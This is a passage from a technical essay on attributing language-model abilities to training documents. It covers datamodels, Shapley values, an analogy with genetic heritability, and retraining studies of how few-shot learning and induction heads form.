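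Redundancy also makes the sources harder to find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught it each fact. For a fact taught by N documents, they measured how many of those documents were among the N highest-scoring ones. With one document per fact, a gradient-based method called TRAK found about 90% of the sources. With 50 per fact, it found less than 10%. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

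Part of the problem is the loss these methods differentiate. Its gradient includes a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so the gradient almost vanishes for anything the model has learned well. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which improved the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points for several methods. But finding a fact's sources is different from predicting a leave-one-out effect. If 50 documents contain the same fact, removing one probably changes very little, so a score near zero could accurately predict that effect and still be useless for finding the sources.

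Conversely, a large group effect doesn't show that every document in the group mattered. If removing 1,000 documents destroys a skill, one of them may have been essential and the other 999 irrelevant. Some may have made the model slightly worse at the skill. Dividing the effect by 1,000 gives an average, which may differ from what any particular document contributed.

Splitting the group can help distinguish these possibilities. A researcher removes each half separately and compares the two effects with the effect of removing the whole group:

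- If one document is essential, the half that contains it has the full effect and the other has none. Repeated halving finds the document in about ten rounds.
- If many documents contribute additively, the effects of the two halves add up to the whole.
- In the redundant toy case, removing either half leaves 50 documents, so both effects are zero even though removing the whole group destroys the skill.
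- If the skill requires two documents and the split separates them, each half has the full effect.

A single split of a group can mislead, because redundancy and complementarity among its documents can offset each other. The test also needs repeated runs if the effects are close in size to the variation between random seeds.

### Thresholds that involve many documents

Pairwise terms work best when the interactions are between a few examples or when the change to the model is small. They fail badly when an ability depends on having enough documents of some kind. In the redundant toy case, removing any group of up to 80 documents has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero. The smallest groups whose removal has an effect contain 81 documents, and there are about 10²⁰ such groups. If the skill instead required any 20,000 of 100,000 documents, a researcher would have to remove 80,001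 before seeing a change.

A gradual threshold leads to much the same problem. Suppose n documents give a model a skill of 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so each new document closes a tenth of the remaining gap. With 100 documents, the skill is 0.99997. The leave-one-out effects add up to about 0.0003, and including the interactions of all 4,950 pairs raises the predicted effect of removing all the documents to about 0.0019. The actual effect is 0.99997, more than 500 times as large.

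Heo and colleagues' formula has a similar weakness for skills that a model has fully learned. In a two-way choice where the model gives the right answer probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's log-odds has size 1 − p, and the loss's curvature is p(1 − p). Both approach zero as p approaches 1, so the individual scores and pairwise terms then give little indication of how the model would behave if it had never learned the skill.

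In the redundant toy case, randomly leaving out half of the corpus or less almost never removes enough of the 100 relevant documents to reveal the threshold. A researcher has to suspect that the documents form a group and deliberately remove most of them.

Another approach is to fit a formula that allows interactions of any size. Let zᵢ be 1 if source i is in the training data and 0 if it isn't. If any one of n sources is enough for a skill, the skill equals

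1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) … (1 − zₙ).

Multiplying this out gives 2ⁿ − 1 separate terms, including one that involves all n sources, so a model limited to pairs can't represent it exactly when n is more than two. It is very short when written as a product, though. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* uses compact products of this general kind to predict the results of retraining.

Its main test involved 24 groups of training data for a small reasoning task, in which several groups taught the same step. Each observation came from a transformer trained from scratch on some of the groups. With 1,024 observations, the normalised prediction error was 0.67 for an additive model, 0.35 for one with pairwise terms and 0.07 for the best tensor network. Adding three-way terms to the pairwise model barely changed its error, and made it worse than the additive model at predicting what happens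 when every source of a required step is missing.

The advantage was smaller on a fine-tuning task not designed to contain such strong interactions. On that task, for the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2-7B, the additive model explained 58% of the variation in new results, the pairwise model 57%, and a single tensor network 67%.

These methods still require a lot of retraining, and even 24 groups have almost 17 million possible subsets. To use these methods on a pretraining corpus, researchers would first have to sort more than a billion documents into a manageable number of groups. The fitted model would then describe the effects of those groups, not of individual documents.

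## Dividing credit when causes interact: the analogy with heritability

When several documents produce an ability together, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit among them, even with complete retraining results. Geneticists faced this problem when they tried to divide responsibility for traits such as height between genes and environment.

### Heritability as a share of variance

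Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures how much the members of a population differ. Heritability is the share of a trait's variance that genetic differences account for. In the simplest model, the total variance V_P is the sum of a genetic part, V_G, and an environmental part, V_E, and heritability is V_G/V_P.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives an example based on twins. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half. If the correlation in height is 0.95 between identical twins and 0.55 between fraternal twins, the standard formula doubles the difference to get a heritability of 0.8. The formula assumes that genetic effects add together. A fuller equation includes a term for interaction, because an environment may affect some genotypes (genetic makeups) more than others, and a term for covariance,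 because some genotypes may be more common in certain environments.

A heritability of 0.8 doesn't mean that genes produced 80% of anyone's height. As Egeland (2023) notes in *Heritability and Etiology*, researchers generally agree that it makes no sense to split a 70-kilogram person's weight into, say, 50 kilograms from genes and 20 from the environment.

### Bricklayers and norms of reaction

The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), illustrated the difficulty with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't measure how much of the wall each man built by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks.

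Geneticists had tried to get around this by dividing up the variation in a population instead of the trait of an individual. Lewontin objected that the result depends on which genotypes and environments happen to be common. What we need to know is the norm of reaction, which shows the trait that each genotype produces in each environment. Here is an invented one for the height of two plant varieties, in centimetres:

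| | Cold climate | Warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Variety 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Variety 2 | 6 | 14 |

Suppose the varieties are equally common, and half of each grows in each climate. Both have an average height of 10, so variety on its own accounts for none of the variance. Climate accounts for half and the interaction for the other half. But if 95% of each variety grows in the cold, variety accounts for 68% of the variance, even though the plants respond to climate as before.

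Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variance. If farmers in the evenly mixed climates grow only variety 2, they eliminate all the genetic differences, but the variance doubles from 8 to 16. Lewontin plotted real norms of reaction for fruit-fly larvae, showing how well larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures, and many of the lines crossed.

Lewontin allowed an exception for additive effects. If the effects of genes and environment add, the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, so the analysis can recover it from any population. The shares of variance still depend on the population, though. Suppose document A always adds 3 correct answers to a test and document B always adds 5. If a researcher includes A in half of the training sets and B in 99% of them, A accounts for 90% of the variance in scores, although B contributes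 more whenever it is present.

The philosopher Elliott Sober defended Lewontin's argument in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sober also emphasised that dividing the variation in a population doesn't separate the causes of an individual's development. To apportion responsibility for one wall or one plant, we must be able to identify each cause's contribution within the process, as we can when each man lays his own bricks.

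### Defences of a causal reading

Most philosophers of biology side with Lewontin, and Northcott extended the criticism by arguing that the analysis of variance is a poor measure of causal strength in general. But several philosophers defend a causal reading of heritability. Sesardic (1993) argued in *Heritability and Causality* that critics had greatly exaggerated the problems posed by interaction, correlation between genes and environment, and results that hold for only one population. Omri Tal defended heritability in terms of probability. As Egeland describes this approach, heritability indicates that certain genes make someone's trait more likely to differ from the average.

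In *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, Lynch and Bourrat (2017) treat a cause as something that makes a difference. They apply this to a well-known thought experiment in which a country refuses to send red-haired children to school, so genes for red hair are correlated with low reading scores. They count the effect as genetic because the chain of causes began with a genetic difference. Many people would instead blame the discrimination. Lynch and Bourrat suggest that calling the effect genetic sounds wrong mainly because people assume that genetic effects are unchangeable, or confuse causing something with being morally responsible for it.

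Egeland makes a more cautious argument that doesn't depend on any particular theory of causation. If heritability is above zero, genetic differences are associated with differences in the trait, and changing only the genetic differences should change the trait. Causes typically have both properties, so finding these properties makes it more likely that genes are among the causes.

These defences are reasonable, but they support a narrower claim than the one Lewontin attacked. They give reason to think that genetic differences caused some of the trait differences within a particular population, but they don't show how to divide one person's trait between genes and environment, or what would happen in a new environment. In later work, Bourrat attributes part of heritability's dependence on the population to an unstable relationship between genes, environments and traits, and rejects naive causal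 readings of heritability.

The same distinction applies to training-data attribution. A method may correctly identify which documents account for the differences among many models trained on different data, without showing how much each document contributed to any one model.

### Datamodels

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) developed a method that closely resembles the analysis of variance. They choose one test example, train many models on random subsets of the training data and record each model's output on the test example. They then fit a linear equation that predicts the output based on which training examples were in the subset. Each training example gets a weight, and the prediction is a constant plus the sum of the weights of the examples in the subset.

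Ilyas and colleagues mainly studied image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data, at about 17 seconds each on one graphics processor. They predicted the margin, which is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one. On new random halves, the predicted and actual margins correlated above 0.99. This correlation is probably higher because it pools many test images, some of which are easy whatever the training subset. But the equations also predicted the effects of removing selected groups of 10 to 1,280 images, with a correlation of 0.96. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images was enough to make the network get the answer wrong.

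The weights depend on the fraction of the data in each subset. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of an ordinary photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If each subset contains nearly all the data, it includes many similar photographs, so the output hardly varies and none of them gets much weight. In smaller subsets, the whole group is sometimes nearly absent, and the resulting effect is divided among its members. In one case, weights from 10% subsets identified near-duplicates of a test image that weights from 50% subsets missed. Large subsets work better for an unusual test image that depends on just a few training images, because they isolate those few. Weights from large and small subsets can both be correct, since they describe different populations of training sets.

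### Splitting variance into additive and interaction parts

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, worked out exactly what a linear datamodel captures. Suppose a researcher includes each document independently with probability q. Let zᵢ be 1 if document i is in the training set and 0 if it isn't, and rescale it to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

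φᵢ = (zᵢ − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

Let f be the model's output, averaged over random seeds. There is exactly one way to write it as

f = c + Σ aᵢφᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼφᵢφⱼ + …,

with a term for every document, every pair, every group of three and so on. These terms are uncorrelated with one another, so the variance of f is the sum of their squared coefficients:

Var(f) = Σ aᵢ² + Σ aᵢⱼ² + ….

The first sum is the additive part of the variance, and the rest is the interaction part. In the best linear datamodel, document i has a weight of aᵢ/√(q(1 − q)), which is the average effect of adding it to a random selection of the other documents. The model's average squared error equals the interaction part. Because the researcher includes documents at random, the weight measures a causal effect, but only as an average over the chosen population of training sets.

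Saunshi and colleagues also estimate the interaction part without fitting a datamodel. They train pairs of models on overlapping training sets and measure how similar the two models' outputs are. As the overlap shrinks, the similarity that comes from pairs and larger groups of documents falls much faster than the similarity that comes from single documents. Comparing several amounts of overlap therefore separates the two parts, and the number of training runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

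They tried this on 1,000 test examples. For almost half of them, interactions made up less than 10% of the average squared output. This supports additivity less strongly than it seems to, because the average squared output also includes the constant c. If a model is always confident about an example, c is large, and interactions make up a small share of the average squared output even if they account for most of the variance. This may also partly explain why the linear fit looked worst for examples near the boundary between two labels, where c is close to zero.

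How much documents interact also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Saunshi and colleagues describe a case in which the probability of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve as the number of relevant documents grows. The documents interact strongly if the output is measured as a probability, but not at all if it is measured as log-odds. A claim that documents interact should therefore specify the scale as well as the population of training sets.

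### A skill that requires two documents

Consider a skill that equals 1 if documents A and B are both in the training set and 0 otherwise, so f = z_A z_B. Writing v for q(1 − q) and substituting the rescaled variables gives

f = q² + q√v (φ_A + φ_B) + v φ_A φ_B.

The additive part of the variance is 2q²v and the interaction part is v², so the additive share is

2q²v / (2q²v + v²) = 2q / (1 + q).

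| q | Additive variance | Interaction variance | Additive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0081 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.1458 | 0.0081 | 95% |

The mechanism is the same in every row. At q = 0.1, adding one document usually does nothing because the other is missing. At q = 0.9, the other document is usually there, so each one seems to provide the skill by itself. The additive share therefore depends on the sampling scheme as well as the mechanism.

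The fitted equation can also be very wrong in some cases even when the additive share is high. The best linear datamodel predicts a skill of −q² + q(z_A + z_B). At q = 0.9, it explains 95% of the variance and predicts 0.99 when both documents are present, close to the true value of 1. When both are missing, it predicts −0.81, but the true value is 0. Only 1% of the training sets lack both documents, so this large error barely affects the fit. The linear datamodeling score has the same weakness if its subsets leave out only 1% of the data. The additive share is then 99.5%, so purely additive attribution scores can do very well on a skill that no document can provide alone.

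If either document is enough for the skill, the pattern reverses. The additive share is 95% at q = 0.1, 67% at q = 0.5 and 18% at q = 0.9. At q = 0.5, a researcher would get the same additive share and the same weights, one half for each document, whether the skill requires both documents or either is enough. The two cases differ in the sign of the interaction coefficient, which is positive if the skill requires both and negative if either is enough.

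A threshold involving many documents can also look mostly additive. If any 20 of 100 similar documents are enough for a skill, and a researcher includes each with probability 0.2, about 64% of the variance in the skill is additive. But the datamodel gives each document a weight of about 0.1, so it predicts a skill of about 8.5 when all 100 are present, even though the maximum is 1.

### The Shapley value

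Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, developed a rule in the early 1950s for dividing the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. To apply it to training data, imagine adding the documents one at a time in a random order, retraining after each addition and crediting each document with the change it makes. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. It is the only rule that satisfies these four axioms:

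- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the difference between training on all the documents and training on none.
- **Symmetry:** if two documents always make the same difference to any set of the others, they get equal values.
- **Null player:** a document that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two tests, a document's value for the score is the sum of its values for the tests.

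The table applies the rule to three skills that two documents could produce.

| | Skill requires both | Either is enough | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill with one | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Skill with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value averages the credit a document gets over every order in which the documents could be added. With two documents, the second gets all the credit if the skill requires both, and the first gets it all if either is enough. Each document comes first in half of the orders, so its value is one half in both cases. Its value is also one half if each document simply contributes half of the skill. A Shapley value of one half therefore doesn't tell us whether removing a document would destroy the skill, as in the first case, leave it intact, as in the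 second, or halve it, as in the third.

Shapley values build in a particular choice about q, because a document's Shapley value equals its average effect at inclusion probability q, averaged evenly over every q from 0 to 1. The effect at q is q when the skill requires both documents and 1 − q when either is enough, and both average one half. The Banzhaf value uses only q = 0.5, which is why the two rules disagree about a skill that requires three documents.

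There is still a good case for the Shapley value as a convention. Suppose a developer wants to share a payment among the people who wrote its training documents. Paying by leave-one-out effects would give too much for complementary documents and nothing for redundant ones. Shapley values distribute the full amount, treat interchangeable documents equally and give nothing for documents that never make a difference. They are also additive, which is convenient for abilities because a document's value for a whole test is the sum of its values for the individual questions. Anyone who accepts these four properties as axioms has to accept the resulting division, though they needn't think it describes how the model learned.

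The division also depends on what counts as a document. Suppose either A or B is enough for the skill, and A's author adds an exact copy of A to the corpus. Each of the three documents gets one third, so the author's share rises from one half to two thirds. If the skill instead requires B and at least one copy of A, B gets two thirds and each copy of A gets one sixth, so the author's share falls from one half to one third, although the model's skill is the same.

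### Traits with thousands of causes

Many human traits have a very large number of small genetic causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, single genetic variants linked to cognitive ability typically account for less than 0.04% of its variance, while twin studies attribute about 50% to genes. Geneticists therefore often add up many small effects to make a "polygenic score". In 2017, Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed an "omnigenic" model, in which nearly every gene active in the relevant cells slightly affects a trait, because genes regulate one another in dense networks, while a much smaller set of core genes affects it more directly.

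Few-shot learning could have similar causes. Nearly every document might slightly improve the general knowledge of language that the ability depends on, while highly repetitive documents contribute more directly to induction heads. The ability would then have ordinary causes, but far too many to list usefully. Such diffuse causes don't have to interact, since a million small effects can add up.

Genetics also shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. Common genetic variants account for no more than about 25% of the variance in IQ, while estimates of heritability from twin and family studies range from 50% to 70%. Researchers call this gap "missing heritability". Some attribute it to interactions between genes, some to rare variants that require enormous samples to detect, and some partly to twin studies that overestimate heritability. Likewise, the effect of a group of training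 documents may be much larger than the sum of their individual scores. Interactions between the documents could explain this gap, but so could poor estimates or many small effects that the scores miss.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Nobody can raise the same person in several environments, so geneticists can't measure norms of reaction for complex human traits. A researcher with an open corpus can train a model on any subset of it, and so measure the equivalent directly. For two documents, the full norm of reaction consists of four results, from training with neither document, only the first, only the second, and both. These show whether the documents are redundant or complementary. A whole corpus would take too many runs, so researchers can do this only for small models or for a few groups of documents.

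Random inclusion also avoids a problem in genetic studies. People tend to inherit certain variants together, so a variant may correlate with a trait only because it usually accompanies the variant that affects the trait. Documents can cluster too, for example because they come from the same website, but a researcher can include one and leave out another. Causal interpretations are therefore safer for datamodels than for human heritability.

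Even a complete set of retraining results would show only which documents matter, not which of their properties are responsible. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, raises a related objection to Lewontin's examples, arguing that they blur the distinction between the effects of a genotype or location and the measurable factors behind those effects. Removing a document takes away both its subject and its repetitiveness, so a researcher would have to edit the text to find out which of them helped.

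The additive share also loses its main practical use when applied to training data, because documents don't have offspring. Animal breeders use additive variance to predict the results of selection. If it makes up 0.4 of the total variance and the chosen parents are 10 centimetres taller than average, their offspring should be about 4 centimetres taller than average. For training data, a high additive share means only that simple scores will predict the results of training on similar random subsets.

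Finally, heritability studies sample a human population that already exists, whereas a researcher fitting a datamodel has to create the population of training sets. A developer usually trains a released model on one corpus, so there is no natural variation to divide up. The right population depends on the purpose. To predict the effect of deleting a random 1% of the corpus, a researcher should sample training sets that are missing about 1%. To find out whether an ability depends on a whole kind of text, the researcher has to include training sets with little or none of it. A document could matter a great deal in one analysis and hardly at all in the other, and both results could be correct.

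## Few-shot learning: what retraining shows about its sources

Researchers have looked for the sources of few-shot learning in two ways. Some change the statistics of the training data and check whether the ability appears. Others score individual passages for influence, then retrain the model without the highest-scoring ones. Removing influential passages changes when induction heads form but rarely prevents them from forming, so the results can seem to conflict.

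### Bursts, rare items and changing labels

Few-shot learning drew wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, and it was puzzling because nobody had designed the model or its training objective to produce it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, suspected that the statistics of natural data were responsible. Words come in bursts, so a rare surname may appear ten times in one article and then not again for thousands more. A model has little chance to memorise what such a word refers to, but it can draw on how the word was used a few lines earlier.

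They tested this idea with images, using a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence gave a small transformer eight labelled images, followed by a ninth whose label it had to predict. In the bursty sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the model could copy the label from earlier in the sequence. A second character also appeared three times, so picking the most common label wouldn't work. In the other sequences, the characters were random. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could also succeed by memorising the labels.

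The few-shot learning test gave the model four examples each of two characters it had never seen, with labels assigned at random for each sequence. Memorised labels therefore could not help, and guessing gave 50% accuracy.

Few-shot learning improved as the share of bursty sequences rose. With that share fixed at 90%, it also improved as the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. Few-shot learning required both bursty sequences and a large number of characters. It also improved when each character had several possible labels and when the drawings of each character varied more.

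Most of these changes made the model worse at memorising labels, and no model could both memorise labels and learn from context well until the characters' frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, in which the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/k^α. With α around 1, as in many natural languages, the model memorised the common characters and learned the rare ones from context. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, never beat chance on the same data.

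This is strong evidence that the distribution of the data can determine whether few-shot learning appears. No particular sequence was essential, since the researchers generated them all at random by the same procedure. But the training sequences already closely resembled few-shot prompts, with labelled examples followed by a question, and ordinary text rarely has that format.

### Looking for the sources in ordinary text

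Han, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, searched a real corpus. For each task, such as spotting spam, they calculated the gradient of the loss of OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, on few-shot prompts. They looked for training text whose gradient pointed in a similar direction and trained the model briefly on the 400 best matches. They then recalculated the task's gradient and searched again, for up to five rounds. They searched 2.5 million stretches of 2,048 tokens, about 3% of the corpus, and selected fewer than 2,000 for each task.

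One pass of training on the selected text improved few-shot accuracy more than training on the same amount of random text, by over one standard deviation on four of the six tasks. On spam detection, the model scored 64.7% after training on the selected text and 46.6% after training on random text, but on a question-answering task the scores were equal. Accuracy without examples in the prompt hardly changed, so the selected text seems to have improved the model's use of examples rather than its knowledge of the tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the selected text, because Han and colleagues reported the best result from one to five rounds of selection.

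The selected text was no closer in subject to the tasks than random text was. It contained more rare tokens, which fits the results on handwritten characters. A longer context also improved the model's predictions on this text less than usual. Han and colleagues suggest that such text teaches a model to work out which parts of a long context are relevant.

This work is less about individual documents than it may seem, because the search saved compute by giving each group of four stretches of text a shared score. The search also identified text that improves a finished model, and Han and colleagues point out that other text may have been more helpful earlier in training.

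Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, proposed a more specific source: parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow the same template. For example, a cookbook might contain "bake the loaf for 40 minutes" and, a page later, "roast the carrots for 25 minutes". The earlier phrase works like an example in a prompt because it shows what kind of word should come after "for".

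To find these pairs, they trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on the earlier phrases and checked whether this raised the probability of the last word in the later phrase. In the strongest pairs, they then replaced that last word with a random token. They continued training four sizes of GPT-2 on the altered text and tested them on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense. In a control, they replaced the same number of tokens at random. The table shows accuracy in percentage points above guessing for the three larger models.

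| Model size | Unaltered text | Random tokens replaced | Parallel structures broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 million | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| 744 million | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 |
| 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 |

On average across all four model sizes, breaking parallel structures lowered accuracy by 51.1% relative to unaltered text, while random replacement lowered it by 1.5%. After fine-tuning on the tasks, the two groups of models did about equally well. Breaking parallel structures therefore mainly harmed the models' ability to learn from the prompt, rather than the skills the tasks require.

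Exact repetition is the kind of parallel structure that induction heads exploit most directly. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues left repetitions intact and broke only the other kinds, accuracy still fell by 37.9%. Even accuracy at copying fell by 81.8%, despite the intact repetitions. Training on one kind of pattern apparently helps models with other kinds.

However, the experiment corrupted the patterns instead of removing them. GPT-2 had already learned to use its context, and the altered text contained a wrong word where following a pattern should have helped, which may have taught the models to stop relying on patterns. Chen, Zhao and colleagues chose this method because merely skipping those words would have left the existing ability in place. The result shows that training on broken patterns can damage few-shot learning in a trained model, but it is weaker evidence that a model trained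 from scratch without such patterns would never acquire the ability.

### Tracing one attention head to its training data

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan studied the ability as it formed, by attributing an induction head instead of a model's answers. They first found the attention head that most clearly behaved as an induction head. Then they defined a number, f, that measures how well it copies. They gave the model random sequences that repeat, and added up how much the head's output raised the score of the token that had followed the current token last time. With f in place of the test loss, the influence formula for a training sample z becomes

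I(z) = −∇f(θₕ)ᵀ Hₕ⁻¹ ∇L(z; θₕ),

where θₕ contains only the weights of that head and Hₕ is the curvature for those weights, approximated with EK-FAC. A positive score predicts that giving z more weight would strengthen the copying.

A sample here is a stretch of about 2,000 tokens, which can contain part of a document or several short ones. Scoring all of pretraining would have taken too much compute, so the researchers scored every sample from the period when the head formed. They then retrained the models with the same seeds and data order, either masking the highest-scoring samples or inserting extra copies of them.

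| Pythia model | Steps scored | Samples scored | Samples masked | Step at which copies went in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 900 |
| 31 million | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 800 |
| 70 million | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 700 |
| 160 million | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 600 |

Masking the top samples delayed or weakened the heads in all four models, and adding copies of those samples made the heads form sooner. Masking or copying the same number of random samples had little effect. The pattern was the same for previous-token heads, which carry out the first half of the induction circuit.

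The high-scoring samples were mostly very repetitive text, such as XML files, computer code, LaTeX, database records and strings of meaningless characters. Chen, Luo and Pan therefore tested whether the scores measured only repetition, which can be counted without gradients. They built a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, and matched it on subject area and unpredictability. The samples chosen by influence still had a larger effect, so the scores contain some information that simple counts miss.

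Different induction heads in the 14-million-parameter model shared many of their top samples, and changing the training data for one head also affected the others. In the 160-million-parameter model, some induction heads weakened, one by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, while others grew stronger. A score for one head could therefore overstate the effect on the whole model, because other heads may take over its function.

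### Influential samples that the model can do without

The top 10% of samples accounted for about half of the total influence. On its own, this suggests that a minority of the data produced the induction heads. Other results from the same experiments suggest that no particular samples were necessary:

- In most runs, the heads ended up about equally strong with or without these changes to the data.
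- High-scoring samples were spread evenly over the period studied.
- When the researchers replaced the top samples from steps 1,400–1,500 with top samples from an earlier or later part of the period, the replacements worked as well as the originals.
- The heads still developed when the researchers masked a random 95% of the samples.

Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that induction heads form through the steady accumulation of many documents' effects. Nearly all text pushes a model slightly towards copying, and repetitive text pushes harder. The head forms once the model has trained on enough text. On this account, individual documents affect how quickly the head forms, but whether it forms depends on the overall distribution of text.

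Both sets of results could be true if a head forms once the influence it has received reaches a fixed total. Suppose the top 10% of samples supply half of that influence, ignoring samples with negative scores. Masking them would double the time the head takes to form, while masking a random 10% would increase it by only about 11%. Neither would prevent the head from forming. If it normally forms after 2,000 steps of a 143,000-step run, the influence per step would have to fall by a factor of about 70 for training to end before the head formed.

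The results after masking 95% of the data don't fit this calculation. Losing 95% of the influence should make the heads take 20 times as long to form, but they grew noticeably within the same period. One likely reason is that Pythia's training rule rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so masking most of a batch makes the updates noisier without making them much smaller. Random masking also leaves the mix of text unchanged. About 51 of the 1,024 samples in each batch remained, and on average about five of those were from the top 10%. The heads can therefore form with far fewer samples than a model normally gets, but they may still need repetitive text.

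The synthetic-data experiment is better evidence that the original documents are replaceable. Chen, Luo and Pan gave the top 2,000 samples from the smallest model to the language model DeepSeek-V3. It extracted about 900 templates and wrote programs to generate new text from them. Chen, Luo and Pan then inserted between 10,000 and 100,000 generated samples into each training run and measured the strength of the induction head at the end of the period.

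| Pythia model | Without generated text | With generated text |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Templates from the smallest model helped the largest one more than its own templates did (0.558 compared with 0.521). If generated text with the same structure has the same effect, that effect is hard to attribute to the original documents themselves. But these scores were measured at a fixed training step, so they may only show that the heads formed sooner. In a follow-up on the smallest model, generated text worked better than the real high-scoring samples with up to 50,000 samples, but worse with 100,000. The researchers suggest that the templates had run out of variety. The follow-up had only one run per setting, so the exact crossover point is uncertain.

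### Changing the distribution itself

None of these interventions removed most of the repetitive text, so they couldn't test whether the outcome depends on the distribution. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested this in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text, chosen so that a set share of the stretches contained at least one repeated pair of tokens. Raising this share made induction heads grow faster and end up stronger, but had no significant effect on when they began to form. When the share was 30%, no induction heads formed during the run.

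They then varied two statistics separately. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie", and "Marie" appears again later. The frequency is how often a text reaches such a point, where a token reappears after having been followed by some other token. The reliability is how often the same token follows again, as when "Curie" comes after the second "Marie". The researchers generated text from real word-pair statistics with 60 combinations of the two values and trained a model on each. The boundary between success and failure was roughly

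reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

At a frequency of 10%, heads form if the repeated pair holds at least about 37% of the time, but at 1% it has to hold about 89% of the time.

The same total number of repetitions can produce induction heads or fail to. With a frequency of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.1, 5% of tokens complete a repeated pair, and induction heads did not form. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5, the share is still 5%, but they did form. How much a repeated phrase helps therefore depends on how often copying would fail elsewhere in the data. A score based on counting each document's repetitions would miss this interaction between documents.

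Aoyama and colleagues also generated fully artificial text. By their main measure, heads never formed when each token was independent of the one before it, even if repetition was very frequent and reliable. A Zipf distribution of word frequencies mattered only near the boundary, which suggests that it is less important for copying than it was for learning characters from context.

These experiments support the claim that the distribution determines the outcome, with two reservations. First, most of the models had only two layers and training stopped after a billion tokens, so some of the models that failed might have succeeded with much longer training. Second, choosing web text with few repetitions amounts to removing a large group of documents, and this prevented the heads from forming. Each document in such a group could still be redundant, because repetition is so common. Of the 41.7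 billion training tokens in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), 31.7% completed a pair that had appeared earlier in the same context.

The other half of the claim, that documents set the speed, also needs qualifying. Aoyama and colleagues found that two training settings predict when the heads form. If B is the number of sequences in each batch and C is the length of each sequence in tokens, the number of training steps is about

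e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

With sequences of 1,024 tokens, raising the batch size from 16 to 128 makes the change start at about step 1,300 instead of about step 2,800. Predicted and observed start times, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. Much of the timing therefore depends on training settings, which are not properties of any document. The equation also implies that a model needs more tokens when the batch size is larger, so there can't be one critical amount of text that triggers the change in every training run.

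If masking 95% of the data works like cutting the batch size to a twentieth, the equation predicts that the heads would need about three times as many steps, not 20 times. That would help explain why they kept developing.

The two studies are not fully consistent. Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect of model size between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and their equation predicts a start at about step 390 for Pythia's batches. But the head in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model grew mainly between steps 1,200 and 2,000, well after the one in the 160-million-parameter model. Size may matter more for the smallest models.

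### What the scored period leaves out

Starting to score at step 1,000 excludes everything the smallest model learned before then. An induction head depends on a previous-token head, which Chen, Luo and Pan scored separately, over steps 0–1,199. A document that helped form the previous-token head at step 500 would get no credit for the induction head. Restricting the calculation to one head's weights also excludes any influence that passes through other parts of the network. The researchers describe their score as a local approximation, not a full account of the causes.

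Repeating the attribution with different random seeds produced mostly the same top samples. This is encouraging, given that the rankings in *MathaMAGICal* barely agreed between seeds. But repeating the attribution only checks for randomness in the procedure, which is a less demanding test than training new models from different starting weights and comparing their top samples.

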